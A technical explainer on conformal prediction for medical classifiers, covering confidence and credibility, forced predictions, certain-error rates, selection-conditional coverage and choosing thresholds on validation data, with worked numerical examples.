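On average, at most 2% of all patients get a wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.98 or more. When a prediction is wrong, the p-value of the true diagnosis is no larger than p₂, so a confidence of 0.98 or more means that this p-value is at most 0.02. The conformal guarantee limits the probability of such a low p-value for the true diagnosis to 2%. Among only the patients who get such a high confidence, the share of wrong predictions can be much larger. A confidence of 0.98 in "malignant" therefore does not mean that this patient has a 98% chance of cancer.

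Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the program uses class-conditional calibration. About 2% of the 980 healthy patients, or roughly 20, will have a p-value of 0.02 or less for "healthy". If their p-values for the disease are all higher, the program will predict the disease for each of them with a confidence of at least 0.98. Even if it does the same for all 20 sick patients, only about half of its high-confidence predictions of disease will be correct.

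According to Shafer and Vovk, the difference lies in when the probability applies. Before anyone has seen the data, a 95% prediction set has a 95% chance of containing the true label, and it would be safe to bet on it at odds of 19 to 1. After seeing the data, one might want to withdraw the bet, for example if the set is empty. They place this view in the tradition of Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1937 and applied the 95% to the procedure instead of the individual result.

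Even specialists often use loose wording. Bellotti and Zhao write that a 95% set with two diseases means the patient has one of them "with 95% probability". *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), which computes confidence and credibility for neural networks, goes further and treats confidence as a probability about the true label. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, found a similar mistake in a medical commentary that promised "personalized measures of uncertainty". The p-values use the patient's own data, but the guarantee holds only on average over patients.

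### Forced predictions

A program can also make a forced prediction for every patient by reporting the diagnosis with the largest p-value, however low the confidence or credibility. *Ensemble learning with Conformal Predictors* (2018), a study on predicting whether patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease, describes forced predictions as an alternative to prediction sets for users who want a single answer.

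Forced predictions have no coverage guarantee, because the guarantee requires the user to fix ε before seeing the p-values. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017) point out in *Conformal Prediction Based on K-Nearest Neighbors for Discrimination of Ginsengs* that getting one label for every sample means using a different significance level for each. To get a single diagnosis for biopsy B, the user would have to look at its p-values and then pick an ε between 0.20 and 0.30.

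In practice, forced predictions are about as accurate as those of an ordinary classifier. Wang, Sun and colleagues used gas sensors to distinguish nine kinds of ginseng. Their forced predictions were right for 84.44% of 315 samples, slightly better than the ordinary version of the same method. Inductive conformal prediction can do worse because it trains on fewer cases. *Discrimination of Different Species of Dendrobium with an Electronic Nose* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that it was about six percentage points less accurate than ordinary classifiers.

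The forced prediction can also differ from the classifier's first choice. The two agree, apart from ties, when calibration is pooled and the score is one minus the probability, but they can disagree when calibration is class-conditional. For example, suppose the classifier gives a biopsy a probability of 0.48 for "malignant" and 0.52 for "benign". With the twenty calibration cases from the earlier example, the p-values are 4/11 (0.36) for "malignant" and 3/11 (0.27) for "benign", so the forced prediction is "malignant" although the classifier slightly favors "benign". A hospital that displays both outputs will probably see some of these contradictions.

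### Low credibility by chance

If there are no ties, the p-value of the true diagnosis is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. About 5% of ordinary patients therefore have a p-value of 0.05 or less for their true diagnosis. Credibility is at least that p-value, so at most about 5% of ordinary patients have a credibility of 0.05 or less. The share is close to 5% when the wrong diagnoses nearly always fit badly.

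The credibility of 0.42 for biopsy A is therefore unremarkable. Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 average 0.5, and Vovk describes an average credibility slightly above 0.5 on a large test set as a sign that the method is working. Tied scores raise credibility; with support vector machines, it is typically 100% because most cases share the lowest possible score.

Credibility is also not an estimate of accuracy. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* evaluates it as if it were, assuming that about 30% of predictions with a credibility near 0.3 would ideally be right. A classifier that is right 99% of the time cannot meet that standard if its credibility values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

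*Ensemble learning with Conformal Predictors* gives two explanations for low credibility: the training set is not a random sample, or the patient is unlike the people in it. Chance is a third explanation, and it can easily be the most common. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are unlike the calibration cases, and the hospital flags everyone with a credibility of 0.05 or less. Even if the hospital flags all 10, it may also flag about 50 of the other 990, so only one flagged patient in six would be unlike the calibration cases. A sudden rise in the number of flags is stronger evidence of a real difference than a single flag. If 150 of 1,000 patients have credibility this low, a new scanner or a change in the patient population is a more likely explanation than chance.

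Low credibility is still a useful warning. Zhou and Zhan found that correct predictions on several biomedical datasets generally had higher credibility than wrong ones, and the differences remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. But many wrong predictions are for ambiguous patients, so this result does not show that credibility can identify unfamiliar patients.

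### Unfamiliar images with high credibility

When the nonconformity score is based on the classifier's probability, the classifier's errors also affect credibility. If an image of unfamiliar tissue gets a probability of 0.99 for "malignant", then by this score it fits that diagnosis better than any of the twenty calibration cases in the earlier example fits its own. Its credibility is therefore 1 and its confidence is 0.952, the highest values this program can produce.

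*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) warns of the same failure, giving the example of a non-medical image whose prediction set is {tuberculosis}. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) explains that this happens because a probability-based score makes credibility rise with a case's distance from the boundary between the classes, whether or not any training case lies nearby.

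Biopsy C has lower p-values than A and B for both diagnoses, which cannot happen with this kind of score when there are only two diagnoses. Raising the probability of "malignant" can only raise the p-value of "malignant" and lower that of "benign", or leave them unchanged. This holds for both pooled and class-conditional calibration. Credibility is lowest at some intermediate probability, so a low value, like an empty set, is a sign of an ambiguous image more than a novel one.

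An example from Shafer and Vovk shows how strongly credibility depends on the score. They predicted the species of an iris from the length of its sepal, using 24 other flowers of two species. The new flower's sepal was the longest in the sample. All three of their scores led to the correct species:

| Nonconformity score | Confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest flower of the same species, divided by distance to nearest of the other | 92% | 32% |
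| Distance from the species average | 96% | 8% |
| Position relative to the gap between the species (a simple support vector machine) | 92% | 100% |

The flower was far from both species averages, so its credibility was low under the second score. The third score depends only on which side of the gap a flower is on, so even an extreme length counts as perfectly normal. Hullman accordingly lists it as a misconception that the nonconformity score measures how unusual a patient is in an absolute sense.

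Scores based on distance can detect novelty if they reflect how far away the training cases are. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* compares each new case with the training cases inside the network's internal representation and gives each training case a weight that falls exponentially with distance. The nonconformity score is minus the total weight of the training cases with the candidate label. An image far from all training cases has a small total for every label, and therefore low credibility. The paper presents robustness to unfamiliar data as the advantage of this score, using the example of a network trained on images of clothing and then given handwritten digits. Neural networks tend to give fairly high probabilities even to such unfamiliar images. The disadvantage was slightly more sets with several labels and slightly more empty sets on familiar images of clothing.

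Other distance-based scores use only relative distances and can fail in the same way as probabilities. With the ratio of nearest distances from the earlier example, an image 50 from the nearest malignant case and 200 from the nearest benign one scores 0.25 under "malignant". This is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.33 of the biopsy at distances of 2 and 6. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* counts how many of the 75 nearest training cases have a different label at each layer of the network. If all of them are malignant at every layer, "malignant" gets a perfect score however far away they are. The method relies on unfamiliar images having neighbors with conflicting labels.

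Credibility also depends on the representation used to compute the score. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2020) measures distances in the network's second-to-last layer, which saves memory and time. But if the network places an unfamiliar image close to the malignant biopsies in that layer, any score computed there will make the image look ordinary. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls a minimum credibility only a "somewhat effective guard" against unfamiliar inputs.

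*Softmax is not Enough* instead uses the overall size of the network's raw outputs, which is lost when the network converts them into probabilities. The raw outputs tend to be small for unfamiliar images. When they are, the method weakens the evidence against the less likely diagnoses, so more of those diagnoses stay in the set. An unfamiliar image is therefore more likely to get low confidence than low credibility. According to the paper, the method is most useful where a hospital has no separate detector to screen out unfamiliar images before the conformal program runs.

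## Correctness and error rate of certain predictions

A hospital that acts on a prediction set only when it contains exactly one diagnosis, and refers all other patients, needs to know how often the predictions it acts on are wrong. The significance level ε limits the error rate across all patients, including those whose sets contain both diagnoses, so it does not give this figure.

### Four measures from one table

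Suppose the biopsy classifier runs with class-conditional calibration at ε = 5% on 1,000 test patients, 200 of whom have cancer. In these invented results, every prediction set contains one diagnosis or both, and none is empty:

| Prediction | Patients with benign tissue | Patients with cancer | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and right | 290 | 60 | 350 |
| Certain and wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
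| Uncertain | 470 | 130 | 600 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The last column gives four measures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 350 / 400 certain predictions | 87.5% |
| Certain-error rate | 50 / 400 certain predictions | 12.5% |
| Unchecked errors | 50 / 1,000 patients | 5% |
| Referral rate | 600 / 1,000 patients | 60% |

Under the conformal guarantee, predictions exclude the true diagnosis for at most a fraction ε of all patients on average. Every certain but wrong prediction excludes the true diagnosis, so these unchecked errors fall under the same limit. The limit does not apply to the certain-error rate, which is the fraction of certain predictions that are wrong, because the number of certain predictions shrinks as the program refers more patients.

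Each measure can be misleading on its own. If a program is certain about only 20 of 1,000 patients and wrong about one of those 20, its correctness is 95%, but it sends the other 980 patients to clinicians. A program that refers every patient has no unchecked errors. None of the four measures includes the mistakes clinicians make with referred patients.

Overall correctness can also hide a large difference between the diagnoses. In the table, the program outputs {malignant} for 100 patients, of whom 60 have cancer. It outputs {benign} for 300 patients and is correct for 290 of them. Correctness is therefore 60% for {malignant} and 96.7% for {benign}.

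The ten missed cancers are 5% of the 200 patients with cancer, 14.3% of the 70 patients with cancer who got a certain prediction, and 3.3% of the 300 {benign} results. Class-conditional calibration limits only the 5% rate, but a doctor who receives a {benign} result needs the 3.3% rate, which is the share of those results that are wrong.

This difference was large in a Canadian registry of 3,434 people, of whom 2,853 had Parkinson's disease and 171 had one of a group of atypical disorders that resemble it. Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, set separate coverage targets for each group, and their prediction sets included the atypical label for 98.05% of the atypical patients. But 180 of the 298 outputs that contained only the atypical label (60.4%) were wrong. The 90% target for Parkinson's disease allows the program to exclude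 the true label for about 285 of the 2,853 patients, which is more than the whole atypical group. Even if only some of them get the atypical label instead, they can outnumber the patients who have an atypical disorder.

### Other meanings of the same terms

Papers on this subject define "correctness" differently. Bi and colleagues use "singleton correctness" for the share of single-label predictions that are right, which would be 87.5% in the table. Bellotti and Zhao call any prediction set correct if it contains the true label. By that definition, 950 of the 1,000 sets are correct, because the 600 sets with both diagnoses always contain the true label. A reported correctness of 95% is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the denominator includes the uncertain predictions.

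"Efficiency" has at least two meanings. Ahmed, Alogheli and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting target profiles with confidence as a service using docking scores*, define it as the share of single-label sets, so a higher value is better. They predicted how well drug-like compounds bind to seven proteins, and trained each model until this share reached 80%. In *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision* (Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues, 2023), efficiency depends on the average number of labels per set, and a lower average is better. The Stockholm prostate study, *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, also calls a smaller set more efficient. The table gives 40% by the first definition and an average of 1.6 labels by the second.

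The two definitions can rank programs differently. Suppose one program gives 800 patients a single diagnosis and 200 patients both diagnoses, an average of 1.2 labels. Another gives 700 patients a single diagnosis, 200 both and 100 an empty set, an average of 1.1. The second program has smaller sets on average, but it refers 100 more patients. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats small sets and single-label sets as separate goals and proposes a nonconformity score that balances them. This score can often reduce the share of sets without exactly one label by about a fifth, but it makes the average set slightly larger.

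The term "error rate" causes the most serious confusion because studies define it differently. The multiple sclerosis study *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* uses it for the level that the user sets for all prediction sets. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use it for the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, which is the certain-error rate. Johansson and colleagues tabulate errors over all sets. Their random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) averaged 5.1% errors at ε = 5%, which confirms that the guarantee held but does not directly measure errors among single-label predictions.

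Software and papers often report quantities related to the certain-error rate but not the rate itself. In *More examples*, part of the documentation for the Python conformal prediction package crepes, the evaluation function prints the overall error, the average number of labels, the share of single-label sets and the share of empty sets. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a comparison of models for cancer data, reports coverage and the share of single-label sets, both over all test samples. It also reports a "rescue rate", the share of wrong first choices for which the prediction set still contains the true class. A program that always lists every class would have a perfect rescue rate, so the rate is useful only alongside the set sizes.

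Some clinical papers use "certain" as it is used here. Hu, Taing and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing prediction of primary site recurrence in head and neck cancer*, call a prediction certain if the set contains exactly one label, and uncertain if it contains both labels or neither. They calibrated on their "validation set", which they had already used to choose the input features, the model and its decision threshold, so the proof of the conformal guarantee does not strictly apply to their prediction sets.

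### Why a 95% setting gives 87.5% correctness

At ε = 5%, the program excludes the true diagnosis for 50 of the 1,000 patients. The sets for 600 patients contain both diagnoses, so none of them can be errors. With no empty sets, all 50 errors must be among the other 400 predictions, which are certain, so the error rate among certain predictions is 12.5%.

The general formula for two diagnoses follows from the same count. Let E, S and D be the shares of patients whose sets contain no diagnosis, a single diagnosis and both diagnoses, and let c be the certain-error rate. An empty set always misses the true diagnosis, a set with both never does, and a single-diagnosis set misses it at the rate c. The overall error rate is therefore

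ε = E × 1 + S × c + D × 0

and solving for c gives

c = (ε − E) / S

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove this for smoothed p-values. With ordinary p-values the overall error rate can be below ε, so the formula gives an upper limit. At ε = 5%, the result depends heavily on the mix of sets:

| Empty sets | Single-diagnosis sets | Sets with both | Certain-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
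| 0% | 80% | 20% | 6.25% |
| 0% | 40% | 60% | 12.5% |
| 2% | 40% | 58% | 7.5% |
| 4% | 96% | 0% | 1.0% |

Even a program with no information about the patient makes some certain predictions. Suppose its scores are random numbers, drawn independently for each diagnosis. It then excludes each diagnosis for 5% of patients, so 9.5% of patients get a single-diagnosis set and 0.25% get an empty one. The formula gives these certain predictions an error rate of (5 − 0.25) / 9.5, or 50%, which is no better than chance.

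Johansson and colleagues write that the error rate among single-label predictions is "almost guaranteed" to be higher than ε. The rate exceeds ε when empty sets are rare, specifically when they make up less than a fraction ε of the uncertain predictions. At ε = 5%, this is fewer than one uncertain prediction in 20.

Their own results include both situations. They tested decision trees and random forests on ten public two-class datasets, using one minus the probability as the nonconformity score. With this score, a program cannot produce both empty sets and two-label sets at the same ε, so the average number of labels per set determines how many sets had exactly one.

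For the diabetes dataset, random forests at ε = 5% gave an average of 1.548 labels per patient, so about 45% of patients got a single label. The overall error rate was 4.9%, so the error rate among these certain predictions must have been about 11%. The rate was about 17% for single decision trees, which were less accurate.

On a breast tumor dataset, random forests at ε = 10% gave an average of only 0.906 labels per patient, so about 9.4% of the sets were empty. The overall error rate, which counts empty sets as errors, was 10.5%, so only about 1.1% of all patients got a wrong single label. The certain-error rate was therefore about 1.2%, far below the 10% the user had chosen.

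### An estimate that needs no diagnoses

A hospital can apply the formula to new patients before it knows their diagnoses. If n new patients include e with empty sets and s with single-diagnosis sets, the estimated certain-error rate is

(nε − e) / s

For the 1,000 biopsies, this is (50 − 0) / 400, or 12.5%. The hospital can repeat the calculation for many values of ε and plot the results. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues recommend using such a plot to help choose a referral rate.

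The estimate uses the expected number of errors, but the actual number varies by chance. Among 1,000 patients, 400 of them with certain predictions, 50 expected errors could easily turn out to be anywhere from about 36 to 64, so the true share of wrong certain predictions could be between 9% and 16%. With 100 patients, 40 of them with certain predictions, the range would be roughly 2.5% to 22.5%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, but this is only approximately true, and only for large groups of patients, because the number of certain predictions in the denominator also varies by chance.

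The estimate is also unstable when most errors are empty sets, because it then depends on a small difference between two large numbers. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found it noisy at large ε, where many sets were empty and few had a single label. For the breast tumor data, using the intended error rate of 10% instead of the measured 10.5% lowers the estimate from 1.2% to 0.7%. If the number of empty sets exceeds nε, the estimate is negative.

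A more dangerous weakness is that the estimate assumes exchangeability and can be wrong without any warning when that assumption fails. Suppose a new scanner produces images that push the classifier's scores towards 0 and 1. The program might then give a single diagnosis to 700 of 1,000 patients instead of 400. The estimate would fall from 12.5% to 7.1%, even if the true error rate had risen to 20% (140 of the 700 predictions). Detecting such a rise requires checking predictions for patients whose diagnoses are known.

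With three or more possible diagnoses, a set containing several of them can still miss the true one. Some of the expected errors are then uncertain predictions, so the formula gives an upper limit on the certain-error rate. In the six-class example from crepes, the overall error was 0.55%, 0.10% of the sets were empty and 99.3% had a single label, so the certain-error rate was at most about 0.45%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest handling such problems with several two-class models, each separating one class from the rest. García-Galindo's *Multi-class Classification with Reject Option and Performance Guarantees using Conformal Prediction* extends the approach directly to several classes. Its method estimates accuracy or recall (the share of each class's members that the classifier finds) for a given rejection rate, and its estimates were reliable on six datasets.

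The hospital can also make separate estimates for men and women without knowing their diagnoses. It calibrates within each sex, then counts the patients, empty sets and single-diagnosis sets in each group. It cannot do the same for sick and healthy patients, because it does not yet know who is sick. A cautious solution is to assume that no sick patient has an empty set. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prefer to estimate the share of empty sets from past patients with known diagnoses. The share of single-diagnosis sets among the sick must also come from past patients.

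### Corrections to earlier formulas

Henrik Linusson and colleagues published the formula (ε − E) / S in 2016. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that it is exact only in the online setting, where the program receives each patient's true diagnosis before the next patient's data. Linusson and colleagues applied it to inductive prediction with a fixed calibration set, where the long-run error rate can differ from ε. The formula is therefore approximately right for large calibration sets but can be wrong for small ones.

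The correction runs the program at a stricter level. Let h be the number of calibration cases and δ the accepted risk that the calibration set is misleading. The new level is

ε̃ = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / (2h))

If the patients are independent draws from one population, then with probability at least 1 − δ the program's long-run error rate is at most ε.

The adjustment is large for calibration sets of the size common in medicine. For ε = 5% and δ = 5%, a hospital with 1,000 calibration cases would have to run the program at a significance level of about 1.1%. With 10,000 cases the level would be 3.8%, and with fewer than 600 it would be negative, so the method could not be used. Much of the adjustment comes from using a simple formula that has to work for every ε. An exact binomial calculation for 1,000 cases without ties allows a level of about 3.9%. The adjustment also shrinks if the hospital adds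 patients to the calibration set as it learns their diagnoses.

The certain-error rate is then at most (ε − E) / S, again with probability at least 1 − δ, where E and S are the shares of empty and single-diagnosis sets at the stricter level, ε̃. Suppose ε is 5%, ε̃ is 1.1%, and the program produces no empty sets and gives 20% of patients a single diagnosis. The limit is 5/20, or 25%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use ε̃ instead of ε in the formula, which would give about 5.6%. But their argument supports only the 25% limit, because it starts from a guarantee that the overall error rate is at most ε, not ε̃.

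Johansson and colleagues simplify differently, by making a forced prediction for every patient and then rejecting predictions with a confidence below λ. If predictions for m of n patients remain, they estimate the error rate as n(1 − λ) / m. Since 1 − λ corresponds to ε, this is the earlier formula, except that it does not subtract empty sets and it counts patients with empty sets in the denominator.

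The two formulas agree when there are no empty sets, but the simpler one can greatly overestimate the error rate when there are many. For random forests on the breast tumor data, almost every patient had a confidence of at least 90%, so the simpler formula predicts an error rate of 10%, but the forced predictions were wrong for only 3.2% of patients.

This hardly affected Johansson and colleagues' experiments, in which they rejected between 10% and 90% of cases. A case with a confidence below λ has a prediction set with both labels at ε = 1 − λ. With their nonconformity score, if any case has such a set, no case has an empty one at that ε. The correction matters more for scores that can produce both two-label and empty sets at the same ε, such as those based on distance.

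On datasets about German loan applicants and blood donors, the conformal estimates matched actual accuracy almost perfectly, while the classifiers' raw probabilities overstated it at every rejection rate. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, came fairly close, but overestimated accuracy for the blood donors when most cases were rejected. The conformal method needs a group of new cases to count, so it cannot give an estimate for the first patient of the day. It also sets calibration cases aside, which lowered its random forests' average accuracy without rejection to 83.3%, compared with 84.0% for those trained on all the data.

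Johansson and colleagues also estimated precision, the share of positive predictions that are right. For this, they group cases by the label that the classifier prefers. A biopsy that the classifier considers malignant is compared only with calibration biopsies that it also considered malignant, whatever their true diagnosis. The estimate then applies to predictions of cancer alone. In the table of 1,000 patients, it would address the 40 wrong results among the 100 {malignant} ones, which an overall estimate of 12.5% conceals. (A hospital can also choose its thresholds to control such predictive values directly.)

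### Coverage among selected patients

The formula estimates the certain-error rate but does not reduce it. In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) recalculate the prediction sets so that the guarantee holds among patients selected by a rule, such as those whose prediction set contains a single diagnosis. They call this selection-conditional coverage.

Single-label predictions can be wrong far more often than the significance level ε. Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès examined prediction sets for drug candidates at ε = 1%, and more than 30% of the sets that contained only the label "active" were wrong.

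Selection causes the problem because it breaks exchangeability. A patient with a single-diagnosis set is no longer a random member of the group that includes all the calibration patients. Jin and Ren therefore look for calibration patients whom the rule would have selected in the same way:

1. Compute ordinary prediction sets and select the patients with exactly one diagnosis.
2. Take a selected patient and a candidate diagnosis. Swap the patient with one calibration case, so that the patient joins the calibration set under the candidate diagnosis and the calibration case becomes the new patient.
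3. Apply the selection rule again. If it selects the calibration case in its new position, add that case to the reference set.
4. Repeat the swap for every calibration case, then compute the p-value of the candidate diagnosis from the reference set alone.
5. Do the same for the other diagnoses and form a new prediction set from these p-values.

The original proof also applies within the reference set. If the selection rule does not depend on the order of the calibration cases, a selected patient is equally likely to hold any rank among the reference cases.

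For single-diagnosis sets, one swap barely moves the cutoff score, so the reference set is nearly the same as the group of calibration patients who would get a single diagnosis, whether right or wrong. Suppose 1,000 calibration patients have the same mix as the table. About 400 of them form the reference set, and the 50 with wrong diagnoses have the highest scores. At ε = 5%, the new cutoff is the 381st smallest of the 400 scores, which belongs to one of the wrong predictions. The program now excludes "benign" for a new biopsy only if its "benign" score is above that cutoff, so many biopsies that had the set {malignant} will get both diagnoses.

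The method produces larger prediction sets and leaves fewer reference cases, which makes the p-values coarser. With only 15 reference cases, for example, the program cannot exclude any diagnosis at ε = 5%. The basic method is also slow. With two diagnoses, 3,000 calibration patients and 2,000 selected patients, it applies the selection rule 12 million times. For selection rules based on prediction sets, Jin and Ren give a faster version that avoids the repeated selection but sometimes keeps a diagnosis that the basic method would exclude.

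They tested this version on intensive care records, predicting a range for each patient's length of stay. Each of 500 runs used 3,000 calibration and 2,000 test patients, and they selected patients whose range was no wider than five days. Among the selected patients, the ordinary ranges missed the true length of stay too often. The recalculated ranges were wider and missed it at close to the intended rate. This supports the method for narrow ranges, but the experiment did not involve diagnoses.

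In tests on 41,127 compounds screened for activity against HIV, the direction of the error depended on the nonconformity score. When the score was one minus the predicted probability, ordinary prediction sets missed the true label too often for the compounds the model rated most likely to be active, and less often than allowed for those it rated least likely. Another common score reversed the pattern. A hospital therefore cannot correct for selection just by choosing a smaller ε for everyone.

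Selection-conditional coverage also does not guarantee the correctness of the predictions that remain certain. Suppose the first step selects 400 new patients and the recalculated sets miss the true diagnosis for 20 of them, which meets the 5% target. If 200 of these sets contain both diagnoses and the other 200 contain one, all 20 errors are among the sets with one diagnosis. A hospital that acts only on those 200 certain predictions has an error rate of 10%.

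## Setting the thresholds for certainty on validation data

Choosing ε does not fix the certain-error rate in advance. A hospital that wants to keep this rate below a limit has to measure it on a validation set of patients whose diagnoses it knows. The hospital tries several definitions of "certain" on these patients and keeps one that brings the rate below the limit.

### Three rules

The simplest definition, used so far, counts a prediction as certain only if its set contains a single diagnosis at one chosen ε. *Trusted Confidence Bounds for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses this rule in a monitor for machines. The monitor raises separate alarms for empty sets and sets with several labels, because they may call for different responses.

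Using a single ε can limit the choice of rejection rates. When Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested a method based on the distance to the nearest past case, no ε gave single-label sets to more than about 40% of the test cases. The rejection rate was therefore always at least about 60%.

A hospital can instead set separate minimums for confidence and credibility, as Gammerman and Vovk suggested. The single-ε rule sets these minimums at 1 − ε and ε, so making one stricter makes the other looser. Lowering ε from 5% to 1% raises the minimum confidence from 0.95 to 0.99 but lowers the minimum credibility from 0.05 to 0.01.

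The limit on low credibility in *Ensemble learning with Conformal Predictors* implies that, under exchangeability, requiring a minimum credibility of 0.05 adds at most about 5 referrals per 100 patients. Requiring a minimum confidence has no such limit, because the number of ambiguous patients depends on the classifier.

Separate minimums for confidence and credibility are useful only if the two values rank patients differently. With two diagnoses, pooled calibration and one minus the probability as the nonconformity score, both values rise with the probability of the leading diagnosis, so any pair of minimums amounts to one cutoff on that probability. With class-conditional calibration, it amounts to two cutoffs, one for "malignant" predictions and one for "benign" predictions. With a score based on distance, confidence and credibility can rank patients differently.

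The third kind of rule comes from predictive monitoring, which forecasts whether a running system will soon reach an unsafe state. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring*, Bortolussi et al. include a model of an artificial pancreas, where the unsafe state is a blood glucose of 3.9 mmol/L or less. For each labelled case, they calculated the confidence and credibility of the network's prediction and noted whether it was wrong. They then trained further classifiers to recognize wrong predictions from these two values.

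Their classifiers learn a minimum confidence and a minimum credibility for missed dangers, and another pair for false alarms. The monitor applies the higher minimum for each value, which gives a rule of the same form as the second rule. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) trained a single linear classifier on both values. Its boundary can be a sloping line, so high confidence can make up for somewhat low credibility. Bortolussi et al. had avoided such combinations because they are harder to interpret.

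Wrong predictions are rare, so a classifier that labeled every prediction as right would score well. Bortolussi et al. correct for this with penalties. If n of q cases are errors, the penalty for accepting a wrong prediction is r²(q − n)/n times the penalty for rejecting a right one, where the user chooses r. With 20 errors in 1,000 cases, the ratio is 49 for r = 1 and 196 for r = 2. The penalties make the rule stricter or looser but do not set a limit on the certain-error rate, which the user still has to measure.

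Learned rules catch most errors. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021), in *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, report that theirs caught every error in five of six simulated systems. But the results of Cairoli and colleagues suggest that a single ε can do at least as well. For three of their systems, the figures allow a comparison on 10,000 test cases:

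| System | Errors caught, learned rule | Rejected, learned rule | Rejected, single-label sets at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled oscillators | 81 of 81 | 5.75% | 4.27% |
| Helicopter | 34 of 34 | 8.47% | 4.97% |
| Water tanks | 85 of 89 | 7.45% | 3.57% |

In all three, coverage at ε = 5% equalled the share of single-label sets to two decimal places. Since the classifiers were about 99% accurate, this almost certainly means that every single-label set contained the correct label and every other set was empty. If so, the single-ε rule would have avoided all errors with fewer rejections. The learned rule had few errors to learn from, since 8,500 calibration cases contain only about 30 to 90 at these accuracies. On a harder system, an inverted pendulum, the learned rule rejected 27% of cases and still missed 21 of 322 errors.

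### A threshold search

For most hospitals, two minimums chosen from a short list are easier to check than a second classifier. The search has seven steps:

1. Train the classifier, compute the calibration scores, and leave both unchanged from then on.
2. Calculate the p-values of each validation patient against the calibration set. Record the prediction, its confidence and credibility, and whether it is right.
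3. Write down the pairs of minimums to try and the highest acceptable certain-error rate.
4. For each pair, count the predictions that meet both minimums and the wrong ones among them.
5. Discard every pair whose certain-error rate is above the limit.
6. Keep the remaining pair that refers the fewest patients.
7. Apply this pair once to the test set and report the result.

The limit in step 3 depends on what errors and referrals cost. Suppose it is 2.5%, the nonconformity score is based on distance, and there are 1,000 validation patients. The table shows invented counts of wrong predictions among the certain ones:

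| | Credibility above 0.01 | Credibility above 0.05 | Credibility above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at least 0.99 | 6 of 442 (1.4%) | 3 of 420 (0.7%) | 2 of 400 (0.5%) |
| Confidence at least 0.95 | 23 of 659 (3.5%) | 18 of 631 (2.9%) | 14 of 600 (2.3%) |
| Confidence at least 0.90 | 43 of 793 (5.4%) | 38 of 765 (5.0%) | 33 of 730 (4.5%) |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right is the single-ε rule at 1%, 5% and 10%. Only ε = 1% meets the limit, and it refers 558 patients. The full grid offers something better. A minimum confidence of 0.95 with a minimum credibility of 0.10 has an error rate of 2.3% and refers 400 patients. (Trying more values of ε, such as 3%, might narrow the gap.)

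The hospital now applies this pair to 1,000 test patients. Suppose 610 predictions are certain and 19 of those are wrong, an error rate of 3.1%. The hospital should report 3.1%, even though it is above the limit. If it went back to the grid and tested a stricter pair on the same patients, it would be using them as a second validation set and would need new patients for an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

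### Why the winning pair looks too good

The error rate typically rises, as it does from 2.3% to 3.1% in the example. A pair can meet the limit because its true error rate is low or because the validation set happened to contain few of the patients it gets wrong, and the search cannot distinguish between the two.

Suppose a pair has a true certain-error rate of 3%. Among 600 certain predictions it makes 18 errors on average, but about 28% of the time it makes 15 or fewer and passes the 2.5% limit. If a hospital tested ten such pairs, each on a different set of patients, at least one would pass 96% of the time. The pairs in a grid share most of their patients, so the probability is lower, but it still grows with the size of the grid. Step 6 makes the problem worse because pairs with few referrals tend to have error rates close to the limit, where they can easily pass or fail by chance.

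Using the same patients for calibration, threshold choice and reporting adds another problem, because each patient's score is compared with a set of scores that includes it. In a set of 20, the patient with the highest score would have the lowest p-value for the true diagnosis, 2/21 or 0.095. At ε = 5%, the program could not exclude the true diagnosis for any of the 20, so its measured coverage would be 100%, however poor the classifier.

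Bortolussi et al. used their calibration set as the validation set and avoided this by removing each case from the set before calculating its p-value. But with this method, if 1,000 calibration cases have no tied scores, exactly 50 of them have a p-value of 0.05 or less for the true diagnosis. Coverage at ε = 5% is therefore always 95%, so measuring it on these cases cannot show whether new patients differ from them. The thresholds can also still fit chance features of the set, even when cases are removed one at a time. Bortolussi et al. did measure their final results on separate test cases.

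The 2023 tutorial by Cairoli and colleagues requires the cases used to learn the rejection rule to be independent of those used to train the predictor.

### How many certain predictions a claim needs

Even for thresholds fixed in advance, a low error count proves little if there are few certain predictions. Suppose a program makes no errors in m certain predictions. If its true certain-error rate were 1%, the probability of this would be 0.99ᵐ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, this probability must be at most 5%:

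0.99ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The hospital therefore needs 299 certain predictions without an error. As a rough guide, the upper limit after m predictions without an error is 3/m. Each error raises the number required:

| Certain-error rate to rule out | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
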